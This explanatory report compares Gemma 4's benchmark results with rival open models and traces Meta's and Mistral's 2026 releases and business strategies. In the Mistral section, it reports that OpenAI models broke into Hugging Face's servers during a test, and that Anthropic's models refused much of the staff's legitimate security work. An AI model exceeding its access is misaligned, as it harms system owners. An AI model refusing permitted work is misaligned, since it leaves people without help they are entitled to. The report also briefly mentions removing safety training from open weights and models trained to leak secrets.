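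Gemma 4 also does better on easy tasks than hard ones when inputs are long. On RULER, which mostly involves finding facts hidden in a long text, 31B scores 96.4% at 128,000 tokens, and even E4B scores 86.6%. On MRCR, which hides eight similar passages in texts of the same length, 31B drops to 66.4% and E4B to 25.4%. A lawyer could probably rely on 31B to find the only parking clause in a long lease, but less so to find the sixth of eight nearly identical amendments.

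Google's claim that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B is fair. E2B is well ahead in maths and programming and somewhat behind on MMLU Pro and image tasks. Part of the gain comes from thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacked. The technical report doesn't separate the effect of thinking mode from other improvements, but Artificial Analysis did, at least for the largest model.

### Gemma 4 31B against Qwen 3.5 27B

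Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* compares Google's figures for Gemma 4 31B with Alibaba's for Qwen 3.5 27B. Alibaba reports 86.1 on MMLU Pro, 80.7 on LiveCodeBench and 85.5 on GPQA Diamond. Qwen leads on all three by at most 1.2 points. But each company ran its own tests, and small differences in setup, such as how long a model may think, can change a score by more than that.

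Artificial Analysis tests every model itself with the same settings and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the version in use at Gemma 4's launch averaged ten tests, including tests of economically useful work and of recalling facts without guessing. Artificial Analysis scored Gemma 4 31B at 39 and Qwen 3.5 27B at 42. The table below adds results from its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). The last column gives the number of tokens each model generated to complete the index, where Artificial Analysis published it.

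| Model | Index, April 2026 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 45 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 98 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 39 million |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, not thinking | 37 | 25 million |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 37 | 100 million |
| Gemma 4 31B, not thinking | 32 | 7.1 million |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 31 | 73 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 24 | – |
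| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | – |

Gemma 4 31B scores 29 points higher than Gemma 3 27B. It still scores 22 points higher with thinking mode off, so thinking mode accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement.

Qwen's lead over Gemma 4 31B comes mainly from agent tasks. On other tests the two models score about the same. They tie on GPQA Diamond at 86% and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, at 76%. Gemma is slightly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, 23% to 22%, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 43% to 40%. It also leads on Terminal Bench Hard, 36% to 33%, so Qwen's advantage on agent tasks doesn't extend to every multi-step task.

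These outside results also suggest that Google did not inflate its own scores. Artificial Analysis measured higher scores than Google did on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the same score on Terminal Bench Hard, and lower scores on MMMU Pro (73% versus Google's 76.9%) and Tau2 telecom (59.9% versus Google's 69.3%). If Google had chosen flattering settings, its scores should have been higher on nearly every benchmark.

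Gemma's other advantage is brevity, as it finished the index with 40% as many tokens as Qwen. Both models take about the same time to write a token on the same graphics card, so a user would typically wait more than twice as long for an answer from Qwen. That delay may matter more to a shop with a waiting customer than three points on the index.

Qwen's users can reduce its token use, however, by switching thinking off. Qwen 3.5 27B then scores 37 and writes 25 million tokens. Gemma 4 31B with thinking on scores two points higher, but Qwen uses about a third fewer tokens. Gemma uses fewer tokens when both models are thinking, but it doesn't give a better result than Qwen at every level of token use.

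### The smaller models

Gemma 4 26B-A4B does less well against its closest rival, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which is also a mixture of experts with few active parameters. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen 37 overall and Gemma 31. On agent tasks alone, Qwen scored 44 and Gemma 32. Gemma generated fewer tokens, but its total of 73 million is not especially low, and it needs somewhat more computation per token.

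By these figures, 26B-A4B may not be the better choice even for speed. Multiplying active parameters by tokens written gives a rough measure of computation. For 26B-A4B in thinking mode, that is 3.8 × 73, or about 277. For 31B with thinking off, it is 30.7 × 7.1, or about 218, and 31B scored one point higher. Anyone with enough memory for either might therefore first try 31B with thinking off. The speed of 26B-A4B still helps with long documents, because this calculation omits the time a model needs to read its input.

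Gemma 4 12B came out in June. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* puts it at 22 and the Qwen model at 30 on a later, harder version of the index. Gemma's score is respectable given that it runs on a laptop, while the Qwen model needs a 24 GB graphics card.

Among small models, Alibaba's were stronger on image tests. A month before Gemma 4 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69% on MMMU Pro for Qwen 3.5 9B and 65% for the 4B version. Google reports 69.1% for Gemma 4 12B and 52.6% for E4B. The gap between Qwen 3.5 4B and E4B may be wider than these figures suggest, because Google's MMMU Pro score for Gemma 4 31B was about four points higher than the one Artificial Analysis measured.

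The smallest Gemma 4 models did unexpectedly well on AA-Omniscience, a test made up of factual questions. Each correct answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts one, and "I don't know" scores zero. E4B scored −20 and E2B −24, while 31B scored −45 and Qwen 3.5 27B −42. E2B surely doesn't know more than 31B, so it must decline to answer more often. A travel company that uses 31B on its website should give it access to the timetable, because otherwise the model will tend to invent departure times.

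### Llama, Mistral and gpt-oss

Comparisons with the American and French models are less close. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 14 in August 2026 on a version of the index on which Gemma 4 31B scored 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Maverick has 13 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B. The smaller Llama 4 Scout is unlikely to do better than Maverick, and AlgeriaTech reports that Gemma 4 31B beat Scout on reasoning tests.

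Open models of this size improved quickly after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. At the time, Artificial Analysis called the 20B version the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card and the 120B version the most intelligent that could run on a single H100, as quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer. Eight months later, Gemma 4 31B, which also fits on a consumer card, scored 39 to gpt-oss-20b's 24. However, gpt-oss-20b has about two-thirds as many parameters and activates only a few billion of them, so it is faster and fits on cheaper machines. The fairer comparison is with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which scored about seven points higher than gpt-oss-20b.

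Mistral had no model of around 30 billion parameters in April, so the best evidence for a comparison is the Arena score of Mistral Large 3, a far larger model. It scored 35 points below Gemma 4 31B. Arena's votes support Google's claim that both of the larger Gemma 4 models could outperform Mistral Large 3, at least in chat.

### Chat, languages and long tasks

Gemma 4 can lead Qwen 3.5 27B on Arena and trail it on the index because Arena measures voters' preferences, while the index measures performance on tests. The two measures also differ for the largest models. Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B were one point apart on Arena in June, so voters were about equally likely to prefer either, but Kimi led by eight points on the index in April. GLM-5.1 has 53% of the votes against 31B and a 12-point lead on the index. Google's claim about much larger models holds for conversation but not for the harder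 work in Artificial Analysis's tests.

The evidence for Gemma's strength in languages is weaker. Its 88.4% on MMMLU is high, but multiple-choice questions test how well a model understands a language rather than how well it writes. Some Reddit users found that Gemma did write well in the languages they tried. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the firm's multilingual test, Global-MMLU-Lite, among the extra evaluations that don't count towards its index, so the index would not reveal a lead in languages.

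Speech results are available, but they compare Gemma 4 only with Google's earlier models. The technical report scores translations of speech into English by how closely they match a human translator's, on a scale to 100. E4B averages 38.2 over seven languages, compared with 34.7 for its predecessor. It scores highest from Russian (49.4) and lowest from Chinese (21.9). The 12B model, which has no audio encoder, gets nearly the same results as E4B on the six languages reported for both, so leaving out the encoder seems to have done little harm to speech translation.

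The research group Epoch AI also compares models overall, combining results from many tests into a single score, the ECI. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists that model at 144 points, the same as an open Qwen model from February and an open model that Google released on 2 April, which must be one of the first four Gemma 4 models. The highest score for any model was 173. On one of the tests, which measures conceptual reasoning, the Google model scored 39.3 and the two Qwen models scored about 29. Epoch AI found an overall tie where Artificial Analysis found a small Qwen lead, probably because they weight agent tasks differently. Neither result supports calling Gemma 4 clearly the best for its size or clearly second.

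### Why the score of 31B fell from 39 to 4

Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 31B 39 points in April, 30 in August and 4 in December. The scores fell because the firm switched to harder tests as the best models mastered the old ones, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the tests.

In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index, calling the test saturated because too many models did well for it to separate them. It also gave more weight to tests with secret questions, which companies can't train their models on. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, 60% of which comes from tests with private questions or answers.

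Artificial Analysis publishes 31B's result on each test, which makes it possible to see where the 4 comes from:

| Part of version 5 | Weight | 31B's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode, changes to real software | 15% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line jobs | 10% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks | 15% | 0.0% | 0 |
| AutomationBench-AA, office software | 5% | 4.9% | 0.2 |
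| GDP.pdf, professional documents | 5% | 6.0% | 0.3 |
| CritPt, research physics | 10% | 4.0% | 0.4 |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions | 10% | 7.2% | 0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 19.9% | 2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, not making things up | 5% | 14.5% | 0.7 |

These add up to about 4.4 points. 31B scored zero on three tests that make up 40% of the index. One of them, FrontierCode, counts a change to a program only if its maintainers would accept it, and none of 31B's changes met that standard. The remaining 15% of the index comes from AA-Briefcase, which consists of weeks-long office projects, and 31B's weak result there evidently added almost nothing.

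Half of the points come from answering factual questions correctly. 31B does poorly on the other AA-Omniscience measure, which is how often a model declines to answer, or otherwise avoids a wrong answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. Out of 100 questions, 31B answers about 20 correctly, gets about 68 wrong and declines about 12.

### The position in December 2026

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a dense 30B model released in August, was the first American open model of Gemma's size to beat it clearly. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Glimmer a score of 35, compared with 30 for Gemma 4 31B and 38 for Qwen 3.6 27B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Muse Glimmer completed 52% of the tasks, Gemma 43%, and Qwen 61%. Muse Glimmer is still unreliable on facts, although Gemma is worse. When Muse Glimmer can't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 82% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen. Raschka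 observes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Meta's own tests put Muse Glimmer mostly ahead of Qwen. This discrepancy is a reason to prefer outside tests when two models are this close.

Alibaba's models then improved much faster than those of either American company. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 points on the August version of the index, first among 135 open models of between 4 and 40 billion parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the model "truly astonishing" because it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Part of the gain came from generating more text, as the model used 160 million tokens on the index.

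The table below shows how the small models performed in early December. The Progress Index, a second measure from Artificial Analysis, estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so that old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they took different tests. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, except Qwen 3.8's, which is from the November figures in its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

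| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Index version 5 | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35B | 25 | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26B | 20 | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | BOSS Zhipin | 33B | 20 | 299 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27B | 20 | 303 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | 6 | 268 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7B | – | 256 |
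| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | 4 | 253 |

Scores on the Progress Index shift a little as new results come in. Nanbeige's fell from 306 to 299 in about two weeks, so the three-point difference between K2 Horizon 7B and Gemma 4 31B means little. But even if the two are tied, K2 Horizon has less than a quarter as many parameters, so Google's "byte for byte" claim would no longer hold for the 31B model.

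The leading models beat Gemma 4 mostly on work that takes many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the Chinese model, which comes from a recruitment company, 7% on HLE-Diamond, the same as Gemma 4 31B. But on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can operate business software, Nanbeige scores 53%, Qwen 3.8 27B 48% and Gemma 4 31B 5%. Nanbeige is also much better at declining questions it can't answer, and it declines 71% of the AA-Omniscience questions. A firm that wants a model to update its customer records would therefore gain more from switching to the newer models than one that wants plain answers to hard academic questions.

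Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December, is the strongest of the group. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, puts its cost per task at about a sixth of that of Qwen 3.8 27B. The stated 35 billion parameters exclude a 20-billion-parameter lookup table, which resembles the tables in Gemma's E2B and does not have to be stored on the graphics card. Its files are considerably larger than those of Gemma's 31B.

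Mistral's highest score in the same comparison is 26, for Mistral Large 4. 智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B has the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, so none of Mistral's small models can have scored above 25.

The new tests also separated small models from large ones again. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, although the company had not yet released the weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest among the models already available to download. The same change widened the gap between the best open and closed models from 3 points to 12. This suggests that Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of much larger models in August probably in part because the earlier tests were no longer hard enough.

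### Tests that would settle the two questions

One way to test whether Gemma 4 31B was the best open model of its size in April 2026 would be to run it and Qwen 3.5 27B on the same 24 GB card, both quantized to 4 bits and given the same time limit for every task. Existing comparisons mostly test the full 16-bit models with no limit on output length, which is impractical on most gaming PCs. The tasks should be new and private, and should include customer questions in several languages, with native speakers choosing the better answer without knowing which model wrote it; factual questions, with a penalty for guessing; and office jobs that take dozens of steps. Present evidence suggests that Gemma would win on the customer questions and lose on the office jobs, in which case Hassabis's claim would be true for chatbots but not for agents.

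Comparing 31B with much larger models requires tasks that range from easy to hard. Version 5 of the index is too hard, because a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from passing, and Arena's questions are mostly too easy. A better test would give 31B, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 a few hundred programming jobs that take a skilled person from five minutes to a full day, and record the share each model completes at each length. If 31B kept up on jobs of up to an hour, a company could use it for those and rent a larger model only for the rest. If it fell behind on jobs longer than ten minutes, the tie on Arena would matter mainly to people who want a model for chat.

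## What Meta and Mistral released after Gemma 4

Meta and Mistral, which Fortune had named as Gemma's competition in 2024, were weak rivals when Google released Gemma 4. Meta had not published an open model for a year, and Mistral had none with around 30 billion parameters. Meta became a direct rival on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is almost the same size as Gemma 4 31B. In October both companies released the weights of models more than 25 times that size. These compete with the large Chinese models but hardly with Gemma.

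These were their main releases after Gemma 4:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Parameters | Main purpose | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | Undisclosed | Assistant in Meta's apps | Users cannot run it themselves |
| 29 April | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open | 128B, dense | Coding, reasoning and chat | Four data-centre chips |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Open | 30B, dense | Agents on a user's own computer | One consumer card |
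| 12 October | Muse Wonder (Meta) | Closed | – | Meta's most advanced work | Users cannot run it themselves |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | 816B, 42B active | Coding and agents | Two Mac Studios |
| 29 October | Mistral Large 4 | Open | 1,000B, 49B active | Coding and cyber defence | Four Nvidia B200 chips |

### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

Meta's troubles started in April 2025 with Llama 4, which critics widely panned, partly over its test scores. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted it had obtained some scores with unreleased versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. The version that everyone could download did not perform as well. On Arena, for example, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, so a developer who chose Maverick for its Arena score got a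 weaker chatbot than the one tested.

*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recalls a more serious allegation, that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the benchmarks. Tuning a model for a test at least teaches it a skill, but a model that has memorised the answers may have learned nothing useful. Meta denied the allegation. Outsiders can't check because Meta has not published the data.

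Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI division. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The unit took nine months to produce its first model.

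### Muse Spark and the promise of open models

That model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, six days after Gemma 4, and Meta kept the weights private. People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, and a few selected partners had API access. Kahn called the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, since any developer can buy access to those. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" but did not disclose its size.

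Muse Spark restored some of Meta's reputation. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 39 for Gemma 4 31B, but developers who had built on Llama could not download it. When VentureBeat asked Meta whether it would continue the Llama family, a spokesperson replied that the current Llama models would remain available but did not say whether there would be new ones.

That day, Wang wrote that bigger models were in development "with plans to open-source future versions", and Meta said in its announcement that it hoped to do the same. Neither gave a date or said which versions.

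According to a summary in Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, Wang told Bloomberg in June that Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed because it had found signs of elevated risk, including biological hazards, early in training. Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because it was preparing to sell access. It released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, along with a paid service for developers.

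Zuckerberg began to campaign for open models the same month, with an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal. On 10 August he published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that powerful AI is safer when many people have it than when a few institutions control it. He also wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and the first, Muse Glimmer, came out that day. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also said it would release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, "in coming weeks".

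### Muse Glimmer, the direct rival

Muse Glimmer is the closest competitor to Gemma 4 31B that Meta or Mistral released in 2026. Both models are dense. Muse Glimmer's 30 billion parameters take about 55 GB of memory before quantization and under 20 GB after it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The quantized model therefore fits on the same 24 GB consumer cards as Gemma 4 31B. Meta measured its speed on recent MacBooks and on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. Like Gemma 4, it comes with a drafter and an Apache 2.0 licence.

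Meta designed Muse Glimmer for agents that run on a user's own computer. Hugging Face suggests using it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants, where people may not want to send their files to a company. Many of these tasks fail halfway, for instance when a web page doesn't load, so Meta trained the model to retry instead of stopping. Users can also set how much it reasons. Its context window of 131,000 tokens is half the length of Gemma 4 31B's, and Raschka considered it a little short for agents, which accumulate long records of what they have done.

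Meta made the model by distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one. Verdict, a business technology site, describes three phases:

1. Muse Glimmer learned to copy Muse Spark's predictions. For a sentence that begins "The parcel has", Muse Spark might give "arrived" a 60% chance and "been" 25%. The small model learns all of these percentages, which teaches it more than the single word that came next in the original text.
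2. Meta added longer texts and many examples of agents at work, with detailed reasoning.
3. The small model practised tasks itself. Muse Spark corrected its attempts, and Meta rewarded the successful ones.

Distillation is one reason a company with a strong closed model can produce a good small open one fairly cheaply. Muse Glimmer fits on a gaming card and was distilled from Muse Spark, so people who downloaded it did not get Meta's best model. A New York Times article, republished by the Oman Observer as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), called the two "nearly identical", but they differ more than some readers may have thought.

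Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. It beat both on half of about two dozen benchmarks. In outside tests, it was also clearly ahead of Gemma, but not of Qwen. Four months after Gemma 4's launch, Google had serious competition from Meta for American companies that wanted an American model they could run on one graphics card.

### Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder

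Meta's plans for its larger models became less clear after August. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Its plans became clearer in October, when it launched a closed model and an open one within four days.

Meta launched the closed model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October and said the model had reached the frontier (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Wang told Bloomberg that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of "both safety and capabilities", but would keep releasing good open ones. Constantin contrasts this with a podcast interview five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models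 and not release them (*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, 2026).

Keeping a model's weights private only partly contradicts Zuckerberg's essay. He objects to labs that keep powerful models for themselves, and a company can let the public use a model without publishing its weights. But his argument for spreading power widely favours open weights, because Meta can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

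Wang's two reasons are hard to separate. "Capabilities" could mean that a stronger model is more dangerous in the wrong hands, or that it is too valuable to give to competitors. Meta's later actions give some support to the second reading. In June, Wang cited safety risks to explain why Muse Spark was closed, and four months later Meta opened an improved version of it. Meta gave this version additional safety training and says it met the company's thresholds for release. But people can remove such training from open weights, as Weidmann did with Gemma 4, so the training alone can't eliminate a biological hazard. Perhaps Meta found the risk lower than it had feared, or decided that one more open model would add little risk once Chinese labs had released comparable ones. Meta also had something better to sell by then, which may have influenced the decision. It has not said which of these reasons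 mattered most.

Muse Spark Open is designed for coding and long, multi-step agent tasks. It has a context window of a million tokens and accepts text, images and sound. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, identifies it as the model that the company promised in August. Meta had said it would release the model "in coming weeks", but the release took nine weeks, and paying customers already had version 1.3 by then. Some observers suspected that the extra safety training had damaged the model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought the training had lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point.

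Meta worked with Apple so that Muse Spark Open could run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with M5 Ultra chips. Each can have up to 512 GB of memory, so the pair can have 1,024 GB. The weights alone would need 1,632 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so running the model this way requires a quantized version, which takes 816 GB at 8 bits. The computers then read about 42 GB from memory for each token. At Apple's memory bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second, they can generate at most 29 tokens per second if they take turns, or twice that if they share each step perfectly. This is fast enough for one programmer. A company with many users would need data-centre hardware, and even at 4.5 bits per parameter the weights require six 80 GB chips.

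Users content with Gemma 4 on a gaming PC therefore had little reason to consider Muse Spark Open. It was meant for people who would otherwise rent or run a model like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Lambert ranked it below both, but thought it was good enough to meet much of the demand for such models. He said its licence was the most likely obstacle.

Constantin suggests that the EU AI Act explains the split between open and closed models. Its exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the most powerful ones, so a company gains by opening weaker models and keeping its strongest closed. The exemption may well be useful for Muse Glimmer, but it doesn't explain Muse Spark Open well. The European Commission would probably treat Meta's revenue threshold like Llama 4's user threshold, which rules out the exemption.

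### What brought Meta back to open weights

Zuckerberg's essay discusses foreign competitors at length but never mentions Google or Gemma. He says the United States and its allies must lead in open-source AI, and that foreign labs have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reads this as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Coverage of Muse Spark Open, such as Mousicos (2026), *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, also presented that release as a challenge to China. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. He even expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

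The rivals Meta itself talks about are therefore the Chinese labs. Its reasons may be partly political. The essay asks Washington to loosen rules on training data and to protect distillation, which is easier to justify as a way to beat China than as a favour to Meta. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes a different aim: setting Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. Nolan adds that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors.

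Some signs suggest that Meta paid attention to Gemma. Muse Glimmer is nearly the same size as Gemma 4 31B, Meta compared its model with it, and Raschka called the design "Gemma-like". But engineers often borrow good designs from competitors, and 30 billion parameters is a natural size for a model meant to fit on a 24 GB card. Alibaba had also chosen a similar size.

The dates also count against Gemma as the cause. Wang announced the plan to open later models on 8 April, so Meta would have had to change its strategy within six days of Gemma 4's release. A simpler explanation is that Meta stopped releasing open models because Llama 4 had failed and it had no good replacement, then started again once it had one. Zuckerberg comes close to saying this in his essay, where he links the new releases to the Superintelligence Labs now being "up and running". Competition from China probably made open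 models more attractive to Meta. Gemma may have influenced Muse Glimmer's design, but nothing Meta has published suggests that it built the model because of Gemma.

### Mistral's open models

Unlike Meta, Mistral never stopped releasing open models. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, and the small Ministral models. On 16 March 2026 it released Mistral Small 4, which Mistral (2026) presented as its first model to combine reasoning, image input and agentic coding, which had previously required separate models. Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and needs an 80 GB chip. That left the Ministral models, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, as Mistral's current models for gaming PCs when Gemma 4 came out two weeks later.

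Mistral moved further from Google's model sizes on 29 April with Mistral Medium 3.5. The model is dense, with 128 billion parameters, so it runs far more slowly than Small 4 on the same hardware. According to LabIndex, a site that catalogues AI models, it runs on four graphics chips and replaces Mistral's separate reasoning and coding models. LabIndex also lists an Artificial Analysis score of 39, Mistral's highest until then and the same as Gemma 4 31B's that month. A company that could do its work with Gemma would have paid for roughly four times as much memory and gained little by that measure.

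Medium 3.5 made Mistral more open in one respect, because the company released the weights of a mid-range model, although larger companies needed to check the licence. When Mistral introduced its first reasoning models in 2025, it published the weights of Magistral Small but kept the stronger Magistral Medium for business customers, according to IntuitionLabs.

The biggest step was Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, of which Mistral says 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres and released a preview on 6 October, available only on its own service. The company spent the next three weeks on further reinforcement learning and on tests with security firms and state authorities, who got a version with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. It published the improved weights on 29 October. A quantized version runs on four Nvidia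 B200 or B300 chips, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

Mistral built Large 4 for programming agents and for security teams that look for flaws in their own software. These teams often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, but closed models tend to refuse to help because the request looks like an attack. Nolan (2026) gives an example from July in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face's staff turned to Anthropic's models for help, but the models refused much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese lab.

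The coding charts that Mistral published with the weights compare Large 4 mostly with the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also include Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. Gemma 4 31B appears in a chart of how often models refuse harmful requests, where size matters less. The press also presented Large 4 as a competitor to Chinese models, as in Stanciuc (2026), *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*.

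The Chinese labs had shaped Mistral's business well before Gemma 4. According to Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Mistral no longer had the best and cheapest open models after DeepSeek released V3 and R1, and it shifted from competing on its models to selling private installations and support.

### How Mistral earns money

Mistral sells at least three kinds of service, since a company that gives away its best model has to sell something else. It runs its models for customers, helps others install and adapt them on their own computers, and rents out computing power.

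First, many companies will pay Mistral to run Large 4 because few own the hardware it needs. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens the model reads and $2.10 per million it writes. An agent that reads two million tokens of code and writes 100,000 would cost about $1.61. Because the model is open, other hosts can offer it too, so Mistral can't charge much more than they do for the same service.

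Customisation is harder for competitors to copy. A manufacturer may want a model that is trained on its parts catalogue and runs without sending drawings outside the factory. Mistral offers such customers Forge, the training system it used for Large 4, and engineers who know the model well. TIME (2026) reported that the company had more than 100 major business clients, including ASML, TotalEnergies and HSBC, and that France's armed forces ministry had signed an agreement in January to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. Mistral's annualised revenue, a year's income at the current rate, had reached $400 million in early 2026, about 20 times the level a year before. The Decoder reports a company target of $1 billion for the end of 2026.

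Data centres are Mistral's newest and most expensive business. In May VentureBeat put the company's investment in sites in France and Sweden at €4 billion. In August Mistral began offering hosting in a region of the customer's choice, which it announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). It plans to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, and Microsoft agreed in July to pay billions of dollars to use part of that capacity.

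Mistral can release the weights of its flagship, Large 4, because a free download may lead to a contract for installation or hosting, and its most important customers insist on having the weights anyway. Meta will not release its flagship's weights because its paid service depends on offering a model that nobody else can.

### Why European buyers want the weights

European companies have a particular reason to care about control, because American export controls can interrupt their access to American models. In June an export-control order forced Anthropic to cut customers off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. A bank using one of them for fraud checks would have had to find a replacement overnight. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was now the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and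 other regulated industries. He argued that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public.

Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, according to its documentation, which advises customers to use Large 4 for new projects. A company that has downloaded Large 3 can ignore that advice and keep using it for as long as it has servers to run it.

But the argument applies equally to a downloaded copy of Gemma 4 or a Chinese model, which weakens Stock's warning that Chinese models might face export controls in future. Such controls could stop the next version, but by his own reasoning they couldn't take back GLM-5.3. His other warning, that a developer could train a model to leak a company's secrets, is more relevant because a buyer can't easily detect this by inspecting the weights. A buyer would have to trust Mistral on that too.

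Mistral's main advantage in Europe is its hosting and support. It can host a model in Europe under European law, without relying on an American cloud company, and send engineers who speak the customer's language. Google gives away a capable small model and would like customers to run bigger workloads in Google Cloud, which some of these buyers want to avoid. Judging by what they sell, the two companies compete more for hosting and support contracts than for downloads.

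Even Mistral can't offer complete independence, because it trains on Nvidia chips and its investors include Nvidia, BlackRock and other American firms. Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI* concludes that Mistral sells each customer control over data, models and where they run, while still working with suppliers from several continents. Most companies would probably settle for that, since a fully European alternative doesn't exist.

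### Whether Google had the American field to itself

Although Meta's new model is closed, Google appears to have faced real competition from three other companies in the American market for open models from April to August 2026.

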